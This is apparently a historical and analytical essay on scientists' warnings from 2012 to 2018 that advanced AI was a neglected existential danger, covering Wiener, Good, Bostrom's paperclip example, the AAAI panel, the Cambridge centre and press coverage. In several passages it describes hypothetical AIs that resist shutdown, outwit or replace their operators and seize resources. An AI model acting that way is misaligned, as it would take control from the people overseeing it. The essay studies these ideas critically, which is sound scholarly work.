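# Warnings by prominent scientists, 2012 to 2018, that advanced AI was a neglected danger to humanity, and how they were received

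## What "dual-use" means, and the warnings before 2012

Between 2012 and 2018, several prominent scientists, along with some philosophers and technology entrepreneurs, warned the public that artificial intelligence (AI) might one day destroy humanity. The physicist Stephen Hawking was the best known. Others were the astronomer Martin Rees, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the businessman Elon Musk. Most of them expected enormous benefits from AI, and they did not oppose it. Much of their complaint was that almost nobody was studying how it could go wrong.

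The warnings contain two claims: that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and that the danger is neglected, meaning that society gives it less study and preparation than its size and likelihood warrant. The claims came up together so often that they are easy to confuse, but a person can hold either without the other. Someone who puts the chance that AI kills everybody at only one in a thousand may well think a dozen researchers too few, because with about seven billion people alive in 2012, the expected loss (the size of a loss multiplied by its probability) is still seven million lives. Someone else may find catastrophe quite likely and yet believe that nobody can do useful work on it decades ahead.

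### Dual-use technology

A dual-use technology is one whose knowledge or products can be used for both good and harm. The term first covered goods with both civilian and military uses, and later writers widened it to include any beneficial and harmful uses. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh use the wider sense in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, where they describe dual-use research as research that has potential benefits but that somebody might misapply or use to cause harm.

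Nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, is the textbook case of dual use. The same chain reaction that heats water in a power station when engineers hold it steady can destroy a city when it runs away in about a millionth of a second. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it further for a bomb. Still, governments have some means of control, because the raw material is scarce, the plants are large, and test explosions can be detected. For these reasons, Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, thought nuclear technology was the easy case. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) even called its commercial and military uses "reasonably separable".

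Influenza research is a harder case. The bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, though it rarely spread between people. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a form of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as humans do. They argued that the results would help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain in nature before it caused a pandemic. In December 2011 an American advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to publish the findings without the details needed to repeat the work. Opponents answered that surveillance laboratories needed those details and that nobody had a workable way to share them only with trusted readers. Influenza researchers suspended such experiments in January 2012. In March the board reviewed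 revised manuscripts and changed its mind, and by June both papers had been published.

Here the dangerous product was a text, which cannot be controlled at borders like physical goods or taken back once it is public. In *Existential Risks*, a conference paper written not long afterwards, Rees separates two fears in the affair. One was that publication would help terrorists. The other was that laboratories with weaker containment would repeat the experiments and accidentally release the virus, which he calls "bioerror", as against bioterror.

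### Misuse and loss of control

People debating AI make a similar distinction between misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with a technology, as when a criminal uses a learning program to write better computer viruses or a government uses one to watch its citizens. This is dual use in the ordinary sense. Loss of control is harm from an AI system that its makers cannot stop and that pursues goals they did not intend, even if nobody meant any harm.

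The term "dual-use" does not fit loss of control well. It suggests a tool that does nothing until someone uses it, and the usual remedies, such as export licences, background checks and the redaction of papers, restrict who can do so. None of them helps if the machine does the same damage when its owner is decent and careful. An escaped virus is a closer comparison, but still an imperfect one, because a virus does not plan around the people trying to contain it.

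Perhaps for this reason, most of the texts that made the warnings famous describe benefit and danger together without using the term "dual-use". Examples include the University of Cambridge's 2012 announcement of a proposed centre for the study of extinction-level risks, the 2014 newspaper article by Russell and three physicists, including Hawking, and the open letter on AI research that thousands signed from January 2015. Joy had earlier written that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology "do not divide clearly into commercial and military uses". *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a paper on misuse by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues, did call AI a dual-use technology.

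The classic account of loss of control is more than half a century older. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the view that nothing comes out of a machine except what its makers put in. He cited as evidence a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position based on past games. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the man who had written it.

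Wiener then argues that a machine's speed can make it impossible to control. People control a machine by watching what it does and correcting it. If it acts faster than they can understand what it is doing, they do not know that they should switch it off until it is too late, even if the switch works. One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Another is a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war. It must learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to learn from would leave nobody alive. If the scoring rules of the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points even if the nation is destroyed. Wiener concludes that where we cannot step in once the machine has started, we "had better be quite sure" that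 its purpose is the one we really desire.

Wiener's machine can cause harm if it is fast and its instructions are slightly wrong, even if it is not cleverer than people, conscious or hostile. But the bottle maker loses only his money. To conclude that such a machine could end humanity, one must also assume that it is powerful.

In his 1956 autobiography, Wiener recalls wondering whether his first duty was to tell others about work that could do social harm. He says he decided to move from the greatest secrecy to "the greatest publicity" (reprinted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017).

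### Good's intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, supplied the missing power. Three terms help in following his argument. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. A superintelligence, which Good called an "ultraintelligent machine", far exceeds human ability in practically every field. An existential risk differs from the risk of other catastrophes because there is no recovery. Under Bostrom's definition, which Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh adopt, it threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.

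The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes a single paragraph:

1. Suppose a machine that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. Such a machine could therefore design better machines than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
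4. So the first ultraintelligent machine would be humanity's last necessary invention, on one condition: it must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The third step is the weak point. A machine might improve on its designers without starting an explosion, because the gains could shrink with each generation. If each gain is half the previous one, the gains run 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and never add up to more than 2. For an explosion, the gains must not shrink like this, at least until the machines are well beyond us. Good says an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but that depends on the returns to research, and his paragraph offers no evidence about them. He was also wrong about the date. He thought it "more probable than not" that people would build such a machine within the twentieth century, in a passage that the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later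 quoted in *Technological Singularity*.

Good opened his paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat complains that people who quote the famous paragraph nearly always leave out both this opening and the proviso about docility. He connects the opening with Good's hope that better thinking would save us from the nuclear arms race and other troubles. The University of Cambridge included the opening in its announcement but left out the proviso, and it wrongly said that the paper had appeared in *New Scientist* rather than *Advances in Computers*. Good's assistant of thirty years told Barrat that Good later changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. In a 1998 biographical sketch, Good suspected that "extinction" should replace "survival" in the paper's first sentence.

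His other writings come closer to the warnings of the 2010s. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline that Luke Muehlhauser published under his forum name, gives extracts. In 1951 Turing already thought that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" at some stage. In 1959 Good wrote that the outcome might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. In 1970 he answered the objection that one can always pull the plug by arguing that a clever machine could recommend its own operators, ensure they were well paid, and eventually replace them with robots. The same paper makes an early version of the claim of neglect, arguing that even if such a machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the repercussions would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about it. Good wanted an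 association to do this thinking and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980.

### From Joy to Yudkowsky

Joy's essay, which the magazine *Wired* published in April 2000, reached a far larger public than Good had. Joy mainly feared misuse. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large installations, he argued, but robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building things atom by atom) would require mostly knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. A small group or one madman could then cause destruction that only a state could once have caused. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

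Joy also describes two ways humans could lose control without any machine rebelling, neither of which draws on Good. In the first, from a passage he quotes, people hand over one decision after another because the machines decide better, until society is too complicated to run without them and switching them off would be suicide. Joy was disturbed to find that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, but he still thought the reasoning had merit. In the second, which he takes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, robot industries outbid humans for matter and energy.

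Joy rejected two ways of escaping the danger. He thought emigration into space would leave most people behind and might carry the danger along, and defensive shields would be about as dangerous as what they defended against. The remaining option he saw was relinquishment, in which humanity would give up certain lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. He admitted that verifying this in commercial laboratories would require intrusive inspection on an unprecedented scale. He called the public discussion so far "clearly inadequate" and remarked that there was no profit in publicising the dangers. People who knew about the dangers told him that his concerns were nothing new and that universities had bioethicists to study them.

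The essay's treatment of AI is thin. Joy expected that by 2030 computers would be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and inferred that an intelligent robot might be possible by then. But computing power alone does not provide a design for a mind, and Joy himself says that in decades of work on software and processors he never had the feeling of building an intelligent machine.

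Rees followed in 2003 with a book, *Our Final Century*, in which he gave civilisation no better than even odds of lasting until 2100. He worried chiefly, then and later, about what a few people could do with modern technology, above all biology. His later paper describes this as misuse "by error or by design", which covers mistakes as well as deliberate harm. He defends precaution by comparing it to fire insurance, where people pay a substantial premium against a disaster that will probably never happen. He says the public and politicians are "in denial" about catastrophe, while they fret over air crashes and traces of carcinogens in food. Machine intelligence gets only a few paragraphs, in which Rees repeats Good's point about the last invention and hopes that robots will remain idiot savants.

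Bostrom, at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, made superintelligence the central concern. The timeline by lukeprog lists among their early papers Bostrom's *How Long before Superintelligence?* (1998) and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) and *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Roughly, they combined Wiener's problem with Good's. In Bostrom's illustration, which became the best known, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips would turn everything it could reach into paperclips, people included, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it, since stopping means fewer paperclips. A stupid goal is no protection, because a system can be good at reaching its goals without having sensible ones. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small charity that later became the Machine Intelligence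 Research Institute. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's 1965 paper and states the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought these ideas to a wide readership in 2014. Before that, they circulated among philosophers and on internet forums, and hardly any leading AI researchers took part.

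### The AAAI panel of 2008 and 2009

Some of those researchers examined the question together once, in 2008. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, convened a panel on long-term AI futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" behind public anxieties and to consider whether research needed guidelines. AAAI's web page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including the chairs. Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich were members, and all three spoke up again in the disputes of the next decade.

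After some months of e-mail and telephone discussion, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The chairs chose the place partly because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on rules for recombinant DNA. But they noted that the biologists had faced sudden progress and a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own scientists found "somewhat disappointing".

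The interim report, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, records "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these outcomes even suggested a campaign to tell the public how unlikely the radical ones were. The panel was much more worried about misuse. It had heard of no cases yet, but could easily imagine malicious software that learned about its victims over a long time and then acted in secret. It wanted defensive research before the first such crime. A third group took up law and ethics, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does costly, unforeseen damage.

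The report is weaker evidence against the warnings than the prominence of its panel suggests. It gives no probability for an intelligence explosion and hardly any argument that one is unlikely. The panel called an explosion improbable even though some members thought nobody had yet defined the term properly and wanted more research to do so. It did agree that better methods for verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable, which is close to what Wiener had wanted. The press gave a different impression of the panel's views. On 25 July 2009, shortly before the interim report, the *New York Times* ran the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

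Five years later Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, told the charity evaluator GiveWell that the panel mainly concluded that AI of this kind lay "too far in the future" to worry about yet (*A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014*, 2014). The chairs had wanted attention to go to shorter-term problems because the radical outcomes were unlikely, and they named no date. The wording may be the note-taker's, but the difference matters. One can answer an objection about distance by saying that preparation takes a long time too, while answering one about improbability means arguing about the probability, or about how large a loss justifies attention to a small one. Selman, in a later set of slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, recalls instead that the subject needed careful study but was not urgent, and that the warnings came from outside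 AI and seemed too alarmist. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traces a new and much longer programme of studies to the panel, so Horvitz at least did not regard the matter as closed.

### What AI could do in 2011 and 2012

The people the panel saw as alarmists had few working machines to point to. In February 2011 Watson, a question-answering system from IBM, beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, whose clues are full of puns and allusions. In October Apple's new phone included Siri, an assistant that could set an alarm or look up the weather on spoken request, though it often misheard. The most important result came in autumn 2012 and drew less notice outside the field. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network (a program of many simple connected units that learns from examples)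 in a yearly contest in which programs sort photographs into a thousand categories. Each program had five guesses per picture. The network's guesses missed the right answer about 15 per cent of the time, compared with about 26 per cent for the next best team. Good had expected in 1965 that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but Selman recalls that many researchers had since turned away from neural networks and that the field did not see this advance coming. He thought the great change was that machines were at last beginning to see and hear, which gave the methods developed over decades for planning and reasoning something to work on. He still listed common sense as unknown. His example was the sentence "The large ball crashed right through the table because it was made of Styrofoam", which requires the reader to work out whether the ball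 or the table was made of Styrofoam.

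## 2012 and 2013: the Cambridge centre and the claim of neglect

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, came to the subject by reading Yudkowsky. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us* traces his interest to 2007, when he came across an online essay, "Staring into the Singularity", which predicted that human civilisation had less than thirty years left. By 2011 he was giving talks himself, and on 30 August that year he told a physics conference in Copenhagen that people would soon build an AI cleverer than themselves and that it might wipe them out. He wished more people would think about this.

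A physicist who heard the talk responded the next day in a blog post, *Will AI cause the extinction of humans* (2011), and admitted to not taking the matter very seriously. The physicist argued that AI was much further off than Tallinn believed, and that a truly intelligent species would understand that life is precious and would not destroy it without a reason. Tallinn would hear both objections again. Readers replied in the comments with Bostrom's example of the paperclip machine.

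In Copenhagen Tallinn also shared a taxi with Huw Price, a philosopher who was about to take up a professorship at Cambridge. Price asked what he was working on. According to *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (Price 2013), Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an accident with AI as from heart disease or cancer. Each of those diseases kills roughly a quarter of people in rich countries, so this was a very high estimate, though Tallinn later said he was not always so pessimistic. Price had not seen a strong case for quite that much pessimism, but he was impressed that someone from the software business held the view and was spending his time on it.

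Price already knew Martin Rees, then Master of Trinity College, Cambridge, and a former president of the Royal Society. He brought the two together, and the three proposed a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). They used "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom, to mean catastrophic risks to our species from human technology. They left out asteroids and volcanoes because these were better studied and probably less dangerous.

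The University of Cambridge announced the proposal on Sunday 25 November 2012. That week, the project manager of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, explained in an online discussion, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), that the centre had published nothing because it did not yet exist in any practical sense. It had no staff, and the founders were still collecting seed money. They did have famous names, a list of advisers and a deliberate press campaign, which he called a "media splash". Nine months later, a donation from Tallinn was paying for the first activities, another Cambridge research centre had agreed to host the new one, and the acting manager was on part-time loan from Oxford. The founders were waiting to hear about a European research grant, and Stephen Hawking had joined the advisers.

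### Price's argument

Price set out his reasons in the *New York Times* on 27 January 2013. He argued that the level and general shape of human intelligence could easily have been different, because the brain evolved under tight limits: it had to pass through a birth canal, run on about 1,000 calories a day (more than twice the usual estimate for a brain) and be reachable by small changes from what came before. Yet human intelligence has hardly changed for many thousands of years, and it accounts for our dominance over other species. Price compared it to a mountain on which people have always lived. He thought technology was likely to change this one fixed feature of human history by letting us get round the biological limits, either by altering our own minds or by building machines that do what brains do, only faster and better.

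The point about biology is the easiest to accept. Computers aren't limited in size by the birth canal, as human brains are, and their circuits switch millions of times faster than nerve cells fire. But a limit that arose by accident may still be close to the best possible, and Price concedes that biology might have reached some sort of maximum.

Price's explanation of human dominance is shakier. He mentions briefly that culture may have played a role, but it may explain most of that dominance. If our brains have not changed for many thousands of years, they cannot alone explain why people control so much more of the planet now than they did then. Since then, knowledge has accumulated and far more people work together. A machine might therefore need much more than intelligence to take over. But it could read most of what people have written and run as many copies of itself as the available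 computers could hold, so it might catch up quickly.

Most of the resistance came from doubt that machines could become so capable. Some critics pointed to AI's poor record. Price and Tallinn had already answered them in *Artificial intelligence* (August 2012), an article for The Conversation. They wrote that people had once said the same about heavier-than-air flight, although birds had been flying all along. Nature, they argued, has likewise already put human-level intelligence into a skull-sized box, which scientists can open and study. Anyone who thinks that engineers can never do the same must therefore explain what would stop them. In his newspaper essay, Price also asks critics how far AI could get, such as to the level of a fish or an early mammal. He challenges them to say what biology did after that point that no machine could do.

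That is a good answer to someone who says "never", but a weak one to someone who says "not for three hundred years", because something possible in principle can still be very remote. The Conversation article bases its case about timing on the doubling of computing power every two years and on the tasks that computers had already taken over. Price and Tallinn wrote that a steeply rising curve seems destined to cross a horizontal line. But the curve shows computing power and the line stands for human ability, so they are bound to meet only if ability comes with power. Joy's inference about 2030 relies on the same unsupported assumption. The list of tasks also generously included driving, although in 2012 cars drove themselves only in trials, with somebody ready to take the wheel. Price and Tallinn did admit that nobody knew how large the remaining gap between computers and humans was.

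Other critics held that machines lack something human. Price is willing to suppose that computers will never write philosophy or appreciate the sublime, but he does not find this reassuring. He argues that what has mattered for the planet is how well a species controls its environment. An automated furniture factory could do terrible damage without being able to do philosophy, if it worked out that it could make far more furniture by seizing the resources people depend on. Price can describe this danger without using the word "intelligence", so his argument also answers the complaint that the word has no clear definition. Still, control might require the human quality that machines are said to lack. A factory that seized resources would have to outwit the people trying to stop it, and for that it would need to understand them fairly well.

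Price and Tallinn's best-known comparison, made in their article of August 2012 and repeated by Price in the university's announcement, was with gorillas. Gorillas are dying out mainly because people control their habitat and change it to suit themselves, though few of those people hate gorillas. Machines that were merely indifferent to us, they argued, could destroy us in the same way. They saw no reason to expect anything better than indifference by default, since we value love, happiness and even survival because of an evolutionary history that computer programs do not share.

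The gorilla comparison explains how a more capable species can do great harm without malice. It is weaker as a prediction about AI, because people can design machines, choose their goals and try out early versions, whereas gorillas could do none of this with human beings. The comparison does not show whether those advantages are enough to prevent such harm, a question Wiener had raised in 1960.

### From no confidence to concern

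Price sees "no compelling grounds for confidence" that humanity would survive the arrival of such machines in reasonable shape, and he thinks this is cause for concern.

As it stands, this does not follow. We lack compelling grounds for confidence about many things that have never happened, and we rightly ignore most of them. Missing reassurance is a reason for concern only if there is also some reason to suspect danger. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the example of a cave that is in fact empty but is still unsafe, in the sense that matters for deciding whether to go in, if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. That is sensible, but only because we know that lions exist and might use caves. In Price's argument, the indifferent factory and the precedent of the gorillas take the lion's place. With these added, the step seems reasonable to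 me only if "concern" means a case for finding out more.

Price goes little further than calling it sensible to think about what would happen and whether anything could make the good outcomes more likely. He does not ask anyone to stop research.

He ends with a comparison he got from Tallinn. Wearing a seat belt makes sense even though an accident is unlikely and a belt occasionally makes things worse. But we know how often cars crash and that belts usually help. In 2013 nobody had comparable knowledge about AI or a safeguard to offer, and the founders wanted money to look for one.

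Dechter (2013) responded within days in *Is AI scary*. He had spent many months trying to build an AI algorithm and was "not remotely worried". He singled out the passage in which Price admits that the workings of the brain may be beyond us, but asks whether readers would bet their grandchildren on that. This is the weakest passage in Price's essay, because one could ask the same question about any danger that nobody has disproved.

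### Rees's editorial and the arithmetic of expected loss

In *Denial of Catastrophic Risks*, an editorial that *Science* published in March 2013, Rees complained, as he had in his conference paper, that people fret over air crashes and other minor hazards. He argued that they should worry more about events that have not yet happened but would devastate the world if they happened even once. He allowed that some of the imagined scenarios may be science fiction, but said that others might be "disquietingly real" and could arrive as unexpectedly as the 2008 financial crisis.

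In a similar essay for the website Edge, Rees answers the objection that humanity has always survived. He argues that people have lived through storms and earthquakes for millennia, but human-made dangers are too new for us to infer much from that record. He cites the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy at one stage put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. Surviving the crisis did not make the gamble wise, since people who play Russian roulette with one bullet usually survive too.

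He was the most eminent of the three founders, and biology was still his main worry, though AI made the headlines. In the Edge essay he applies the term "dual use" to cyber technology and synthetic biology, which millions of people might one day be able to misuse. He raises AI in only one question, whether a network of computers could develop a mind of its own, and labels it a science fiction scenario. He had also publicly offered to bet that a biological disaster would kill about a million people.

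His contrast with air crashes is a little unfair, since flying is safe partly because people have worried about every crash. But investigators could learn from those crashes, and no one would be left to learn from a catastrophe that killed everyone.

Calculating the expected loss makes the complaint more exact. A 1-in-1,000 chance that AI kills everyone means an expected 7 million deaths, or 70,000 a year if the chance is spread over a century. Airliner crashes killed fewer than a thousand people a year at the time, so on this measure the danger from AI was at least seventy times as large. Road accidents were a larger danger still, killing more than a million people a year. But neglect depends on how much work people are already doing, and thousands of engineers and officials worked on road safety while very few people worked on the danger from AI. It also depends on whether more work would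 help, which the calculation leaves out.

Counting people who are not yet born makes Bostrom's estimate of the loss far larger. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, there could be 10<sup>16</sup> future lives of normal length. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. For simplicity, Bostrom assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whenever it occurs, even if the person never comes to exist. He does not defend these assumptions in the paper, and many philosophers reject at least one of them.

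### The objection from tiny probabilities

With numbers this large, somebody can invent almost any danger, give it a one-in-a-trillion chance, and still claim an expected loss of ten thousand lives. Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's, raises the problem in *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic* with the example of summoning demons. Most people would refuse to spend any money on studying that risk, and many put AI in the same category. Bostrom admits in a note that extremely small chances raise unresolved issues for this kind of reasoning, but leaves them aside.

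Sandberg considers ignoring any risk below 1 in 7 billion a year, because even a disaster that killed everybody would then mean less than one expected death a year. But counting future generations lowers that threshold to absurdly small numbers. He also doubts that anyone can show a risk is as low as 1 in 7 billion. If each argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, it would take three or four independent ones to do so.

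Bostrom makes the same point against false reassurance. Suppose a scientific analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is badly flawed, in which case the chance of disaster would be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. This is a fair warning to anyone who is sure that nothing can go wrong, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of the danger, because both 1-in-1,000 figures are made up as well.

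Another answer is that the argument, as its supporters made it, did not depend on chances as small as one in a trillion. Bostrom reports that those who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent. An informal poll, mostly of academic experts on global catastrophes, gave a median of 19 per cent for human extinction by 2100. The British government's Stern Review of climate economics assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, or 9.5 per cent over a century. These figures are poor evidence for the size of the risk. Bostrom concedes that the people polled may not be representative. The Stern figure was an assumption used in discounting future benefits, and neither number is about AI alone.

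The best reply is that studying the risk costs little. Sandberg imagines a large asteroid that might hit the Earth, with astronomers giving very different estimates of the probability. Most people would pay for better observations, even if they thought a collision unlikely, because they would then know whether to act. They could think this a good use of a few salaries without accepting claims about an astronomical number of future lives. On this view, AI differs from demons because experts disagree about AI. In 2012 the disagreement was rather lopsided, since the AAAI panel had been sceptical, but the panel had given hardly any argument, and the Cambridge founders needed only a few salaries to begin.

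The reply gets weaker as the demands grow. Bostrom himself warns that politicians could exploit speculative dangers to justify aggression, oppressive security services or limits on civil liberties. He also warns that clumsy precautions could easily raise the total risk.

### Why so few people studied it

Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, had asked in 2004 why governments did so little about catastrophes. In *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, a chapter of a book on the subject, he argued that the danger was growing with the pace of science. Employment in American science and engineering had grown by 4.9 per cent a year between 1980 and 2000, more than four times as fast as employment overall. Nuclear and biological weapons were becoming cheaper and easier to make, putting them within reach of small groups. The public was arguing about the federal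 deficit, drug addiction and same-sex marriage. Posner did not think these issues trivial, but they could not cause extinction. There was so little systematic analysis that nobody could say how much of the government's research budget, about $120 billion a year, was spent on protecting against catastrophe.

The one figure he gave was for federal spending on defence against terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This spending rose from under $600 million in 2002 to more than $2 billion in 2003, soon after the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed. The rise suggests that governments pay for protection after a disaster, which would be too late in the case of extinction.

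Bostrom added an economic reason for the neglect. Safety from extinction benefits everyone, whether or not they paid for it, so even a large country that funded it would receive only a small part of the benefit. Most of the people who stand to gain have not been born and cannot contribute. He also feared that any new research money would go to minor risks that existing disciplines knew how to study.

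The Cambridge founders stressed that embarrassment could lead researchers to neglect the risks. In the University of Cambridge's announcement, Price grants that the ideas can seem far-fetched, like science fiction. He regards this as an extra danger, because if the risks are real, "sociological reasons" may keep serious researchers away from them. Hui (2012), in *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, an Associated Press report, quotes him as saying that people tend to regard the subject as a "flakey concern" and that he wanted to push it forward in "the respectable scientific community". This is why the founders drew on an old university and a former president of the Royal Society. A year later, in *The overlooked risks that threaten our world*, Rees told an interviewer that an iPhone would have looked like magic fifty years earlier, but also that the centre had to separate the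 risks worth thinking about from those that really were science fiction.

Bostrom made the comparison that people remembered. In August 2012 he searched Scopus, a large database of academic papers, for "dung beetle", "Star Trek", "zinc oxalate" and "human extinction", and drew a bar chart of the results. *Endgame Philosophy*, a critical essay on his work, gives about 900 papers for dung beetles and fewer than 50 for human extinction. A forum user later checked the claim in *Are there more papers on dung beetles than human extinction* and found it was true.

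Bostrom counted papers that used exact phrases. A paper on nuclear winter, engineered viruses or the control of intelligent machines would be missing from the last bar unless it happened to use the words "human extinction", while almost any paper on dung beetles has to use that name or the Latin one. None of the four phrases concerns AI. A small number of papers also doesn't show that more would be useful. Bostrom's complaint was that few people had chosen his topic, so Popular Science's *Oxford Institute Forecasts The Possible Doom Of Humanity* missed the point when it called the complaint "amusingly wrong-headed" on the ground that somebody will make a life's work of any topic that exists. His chart is reasonable evidence that hardly anyone studied extinction as a subject in its own right, but it is poor evidence of how many people worked on its possible causes. The subject has since grown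 a good deal. *Democratising Risk*, another critical work, reports that institutions devoted to existential risk have received hundreds of millions of dollars from donors.

### Terminators in the newspapers

The press campaign of November 2012 tested Price's worry about science fiction. A participant in the discussion of *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* went through 16 of the news stories. Eight carried a picture from the *Terminator* films, in which a military computer network turns on humanity, and eleven mentioned the films. Only *New Scientist* had no Terminator picture and no reference to Arnold Schwarzenegger or HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The university's own announcement also mentioned *2001* and carried a picture labelled "Light cycles", the name of the racing machines in the film *Tron*.

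The articles were often more sober than their headlines. The BBC's *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* carried a photograph of the Terminator, but it quoted Price's fear of "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". He had told reporters that it was dangerous to dismiss the risks because nobody knew how serious they were. The BBC reported this as a warning against dismissing "a potential robot uprising", although he was not predicting an uprising. According to one headline that Sandberg collected, readers were more likely to die from robots than from cancer, although Tallinn had been speaking only of his own chances, as he saw them in his gloomier moments.

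Journalists also drew on one another's reports. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) cited the BBC and described the danger as robots taking over the world, "Terminator style". Hill, a columnist for a local Canadian paper, also worked from the BBC report in *Robot uprising to be studied*. He found three of the centre's four subjects perfectly reasonable and mocked the fourth as science fiction. Legge's *Will machines kill mankind* (2012), in the *Independent*, had a gentler picture, of a robot that plays the violin. Coghlan's *Mega-risks that could drive us to extinction* (2012), in *New Scientist*, listed robots beyond our control alongside nuclear war, laboratory-made plagues and climate change.

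Sandberg thought such coverage did damage. He argued that people decide very quickly whether a message is silly, based on what it resembles and who else believes it, so a serious idea shown next to a red-eyed robot looks silly too. Researchers could avoid this by making their work too dull for newspapers to cover, but then the public and the people who award grants would not care about it. He preferred to lead an audience slowly from one sensible claim to the next. That might take a lifetime, and no press campaign can do it. The campaign did introduce the term "existential risk" to many people who had not heard it before, which the Oxford project manager considered a gain.

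Rees gave his own account in a short, clear *Guardian* article. Its heading mentioned the Terminator, but the article contained no science fiction and dealt more with other dangers than with AI.

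## 2014: the article by Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek published *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines* on the American news site HuffPost, around the weekend the Hollywood film *Transcendence* opened. The article began with the film, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose wife loads his mind into a computer as he is dying. The four scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction was tempting but might be the worst mistake people had ever made.

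The *Independent*, a London newspaper, ran nearly the same text by Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) on 1 May. Its headline named only Hawking. The trade magazine Electronic Design mentioned his coauthors, but did not name them, in the title of its report, *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger*.

Three of the four were physicists. Hawking worked on quantum gravity at Cambridge, Wilczek had a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force, and Tegmark was a cosmologist. Wilczek and Tegmark both taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Only Russell worked on AI. Tegmark seems to have organised the article. The Humanist's *Cosmic Quest* said that year that he had "rallied" Hawking and other prominent figures, and several of the article's phrases come from *Life As We Know It*, an essay he wrote for Edge about a year earlier.

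### The argument in order

The four scientists begin by listing recent advances, including self-driving cars, the computer that won at *Jeopardy!* and the assistants on mobile phones. They call these symptoms of an "IT arms race" driven by unprecedented investment, and expect the coming decades to bring far more. The investment was real, and Russell had told GiveWell in February that a marginal improvement in an algorithm could be worth billions of dollars to a company. The examples are less impressive, since each system did one narrow job, and the list omits the 2012 photograph-sorting network, which was better evidence of progress than any of them.

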